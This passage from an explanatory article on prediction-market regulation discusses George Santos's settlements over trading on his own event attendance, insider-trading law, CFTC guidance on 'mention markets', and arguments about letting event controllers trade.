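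Santos agreed to repay $17,569.98 in profits, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stay out of the markets for three years. He did not admit wrongdoing. His lawyer said that Santos honestly bet on attending and changed sides when winter weather disrupted his journey, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission fines George Santos for alleged manipulative trading*. Reuters and others had reported a Justice Department investigation, but the department said on the day of the settlement that it wasn't investigating him.

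No court has ruled on the lawyer's version of events, because the case settled. Santos began buying No soon after telling everyone he would be there, which casts some doubt on that version. If it were true, Santos would have traded on an event he controlled without deceiving anybody. The CFTC's charge of manipulation would then have been much harder to make, but he would still have broken Rule 5.17(z).

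Kalshi brought its own case on that basis and others. In its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), effective 28 August, Kalshi banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356. The penalty was about four times his profit as calculated by Kalshi, whose figure was slightly higher than the CFTC's. Kalshi had said earlier that it would try to use any money it recovered to reimburse the traders he had affected.

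### Why it matters whose information it was

The CFTC didn't charge George Santos with insider trading, though most people would probably call it that, as NOTUS does in its headline, *George Santos Settles Kalshi Insider Trading Case With the CFTC*. In US law, knowing more than the other traders isn't an offence by itself. The usual theory of insider trading, called misappropriation, is that someone got confidential information from a source who trusted him and deceived that source by secretly trading on it. Santos's travel plans were his own, so, as Akin puts it, he couldn't misappropriate them from himself.

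The comparison with other traders makes this clearer.

| Trader | Contract | Source of the information | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Santos | His attendance at the address | Himself | Manipulation |
| Gannon Ken Van Dyke, soldier | The removal of Venezuela's president | The US military | Insider trading |
| Michele Spagnuolo, Google engineer | Google's "Year in Search" rankings | Google | Insider trading |

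The case against Van Dyke was the CFTC's first insider-trading complaint about event contracts, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The complaint alleges that he used classified intelligence to trade on Polymarket. In August 2026 a former White House teleprompter operator named Perez settled with the agency over trades on contracts about which words a speaker would use. The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026) reports that the agency cut his civil penalty by roughly 40% because he cooperated. A teleprompter operator may know a speech's wording in advance without having chosen it.

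Akin considers a variation in which one of Santos's staff learned that his flight was cancelled and bought No before Santos announced it. The staff member might have faced an insider-trading charge. The trade would have been the same and based on the same fact, but they would have betrayed an employer's trust. The people on the other side of the trade would have lost the same amount either way.

The law is lenient about trading on one's own information because commodity markets exist largely for people who have such information. A grain company knows how much wheat it intends to buy next month, and a farmer knows before anybody else that his crop has failed. Both use futures markets to protect themselves, which they couldn't do if they had to announce their plans first. When the CFTC adopted Regulation 180.1 in 2011, it noted that these markets had long allowed people to trade on non-public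 information they had obtained lawfully.

This reasoning works for wheat because one farmer's crop hardly affects the price. But a contract on whether Santos attends a speech depends almost entirely on him, and he has no business risk to hedge. The usual reason for tolerating trades on one's own information therefore barely applies to him, even though the insider-trading rules, as worded, don't prohibit his trades.

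Kalshi's notice against Santos also lists Rule 5.17(y), which prohibits members from trading on an event if they have important non-public information about it. The notice describes the rule as applying whether or not the member owes anybody a duty. The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) says that some exchanges forbid more than the CFTC or the Justice Department may be able to pursue. A person who controls an event and trades on it without saying anything misleading therefore breaks Kalshi's rules, but it is uncertain whether he breaks federal law.

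### Contracts on what someone will say

A ban on trading does not stop someone from changing the event without placing a bet. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, was finishing the company's quarterly earnings call. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had staked about $84,000 on which words would be said. Armstrong told his listeners that he had been following the market, then recited "Bitcoin", "Ethereum", "blockchain", "staking" and "Web3" to make sure they all got in. He later said he had done it spontaneously, as a joke, after a colleague posted a link to the market.

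There is no sign that he had money on it, and most people took it as a bit of fun. But because of the joke, anyone who had bet against a word that hadn't yet come up lost money to those who had bet on it. The episode also shows how poor a forecast such a price may be. An investor might learn something about a company's plans for staking from the price of a contract on whether the company will mention it. Once the chief executive is reading from the list, the price only forecasts whether he will make the joke.

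In September 2026, CFTC staff addressed "mention markets", their name for contracts on whether a named person will say certain words, attend an event or interact with someone. National Law Review's *Don’t Mention It… The CFTC Places New Guardrails on Mention Markets* explains that staff may now presume such contracts are easy to manipulate, so an exchange has to make a stronger case for listing them. The staff's example is a podcast host who can say a catchphrase whenever he likes. A listener who has bet on the catchphrase can also get him to say it by sending in a question or paying for an acknowledgement on air.

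An exchange can rebut the presumption. Staff will consider whether legal or professional duties would deter the speaker from tailoring his words to the market, whether outsiders could pressure him, how publicly his words can be verified, and what controls the exchange has. A central bank governor reading a prepared statement would do fairly well on legal and professional duties, while the podcast host would do badly on nearly all of these criteria.

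The agency followed its advice with an order, and in November 2026 Kalshi responded by suspending its contracts on what President Trump would say, as CBS News reported in *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026). This restricts the contract instead of the trader. It would have covered Armstrong's case, which no trading ban could, and it doesn't require anyone to find out who is behind an account.

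### The case for letting them trade

Henry Manne argued in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* that insiders' trades move prices towards the truth. His argument also applies to event contracts, and Hanson gives much the same reason for wanting people with inside information to trade in decision markets. Santos knew more about his own plans than all the other traders combined, so if he can't trade, the price comes entirely from people who are guessing.

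A person with control over an event can also tell everybody what she is going to do, without spending any money. Trading makes her statement more credible because she loses money if she does the opposite, but only while she keeps the contracts. Santos bought contracts, posted, and then sold them, so his trades guaranteed nothing. An exchange could require people like him to hold their contracts until the event, which would make their trades more informative but would give them a stronger reason to bring the event about.

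Paying people for news about their own plans also encourages them to keep it secret beforehand. The manager who has decided to hire an editor can profit only if other traders don't know yet, so she has a reason not to tell the director until she has finished buying. The price would eventually be accurate, but she could have told him the same thing earlier. A price would be most useful for revealing secrets such as a chief executive's plan to resign, but the people who hold such secrets mostly owe a duty to somebody else, and insider-trading rules would forbid them to trade.

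The main reply is that such trades pay people to change events, as they could pay the manager to withhold her chapter. How serious this is depends on what the trader would have to give up to change the event. If Buckhout staked $1,000 at even odds, each extra percentage point in her chance of winning was worth $20 to her, far less than the value of a seat in Congress. The podcast host gives up nothing by saying his catchphrase, so even a small bet could decide whether he says it. On this reasoning, exchanges have a good case for banning trades, or the contracts themselves, when one person can settle the result with little sacrifice. The case for barring the voter, whom Kalshi's rule would exclude if read literally, is much weaker.

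Securities law offers a compromise. American executives may own shares in their own companies but may not sell them short (bet on the price falling), and they generally have to report their trades within two business days. An exchange could similarly let a candidate buy contracts on her own victory, under her own name, but not on her defeat. This would bring back disclosure in a form that other traders could see and check.

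The compromise wouldn't work for a contract like the one on Santos, where there is no outcome he ought to want. It also gives candidates a cheap way to advertise. If a few thousand dollars can move a thinly traded contract from 45 cents to 55, a campaign may decide the headlines are worth the money, and the price will then partly reflect the size of the campaign's budget.

Even a bet on success can distort what the bettor does. Pete Rose bet on the Cincinnati Reds to win while he was managing them. Baseball's investigators found no evidence that he had ever bet against his team, but he received a lifetime ban in 1989. A manager with money on tonight's game has a reason to use a tired pitcher who should rest for tomorrow. The publishing manager would be similarly tempted if she held contracts that paid out if she met the 30 June date, because she could meet it by skipping the proofreading.
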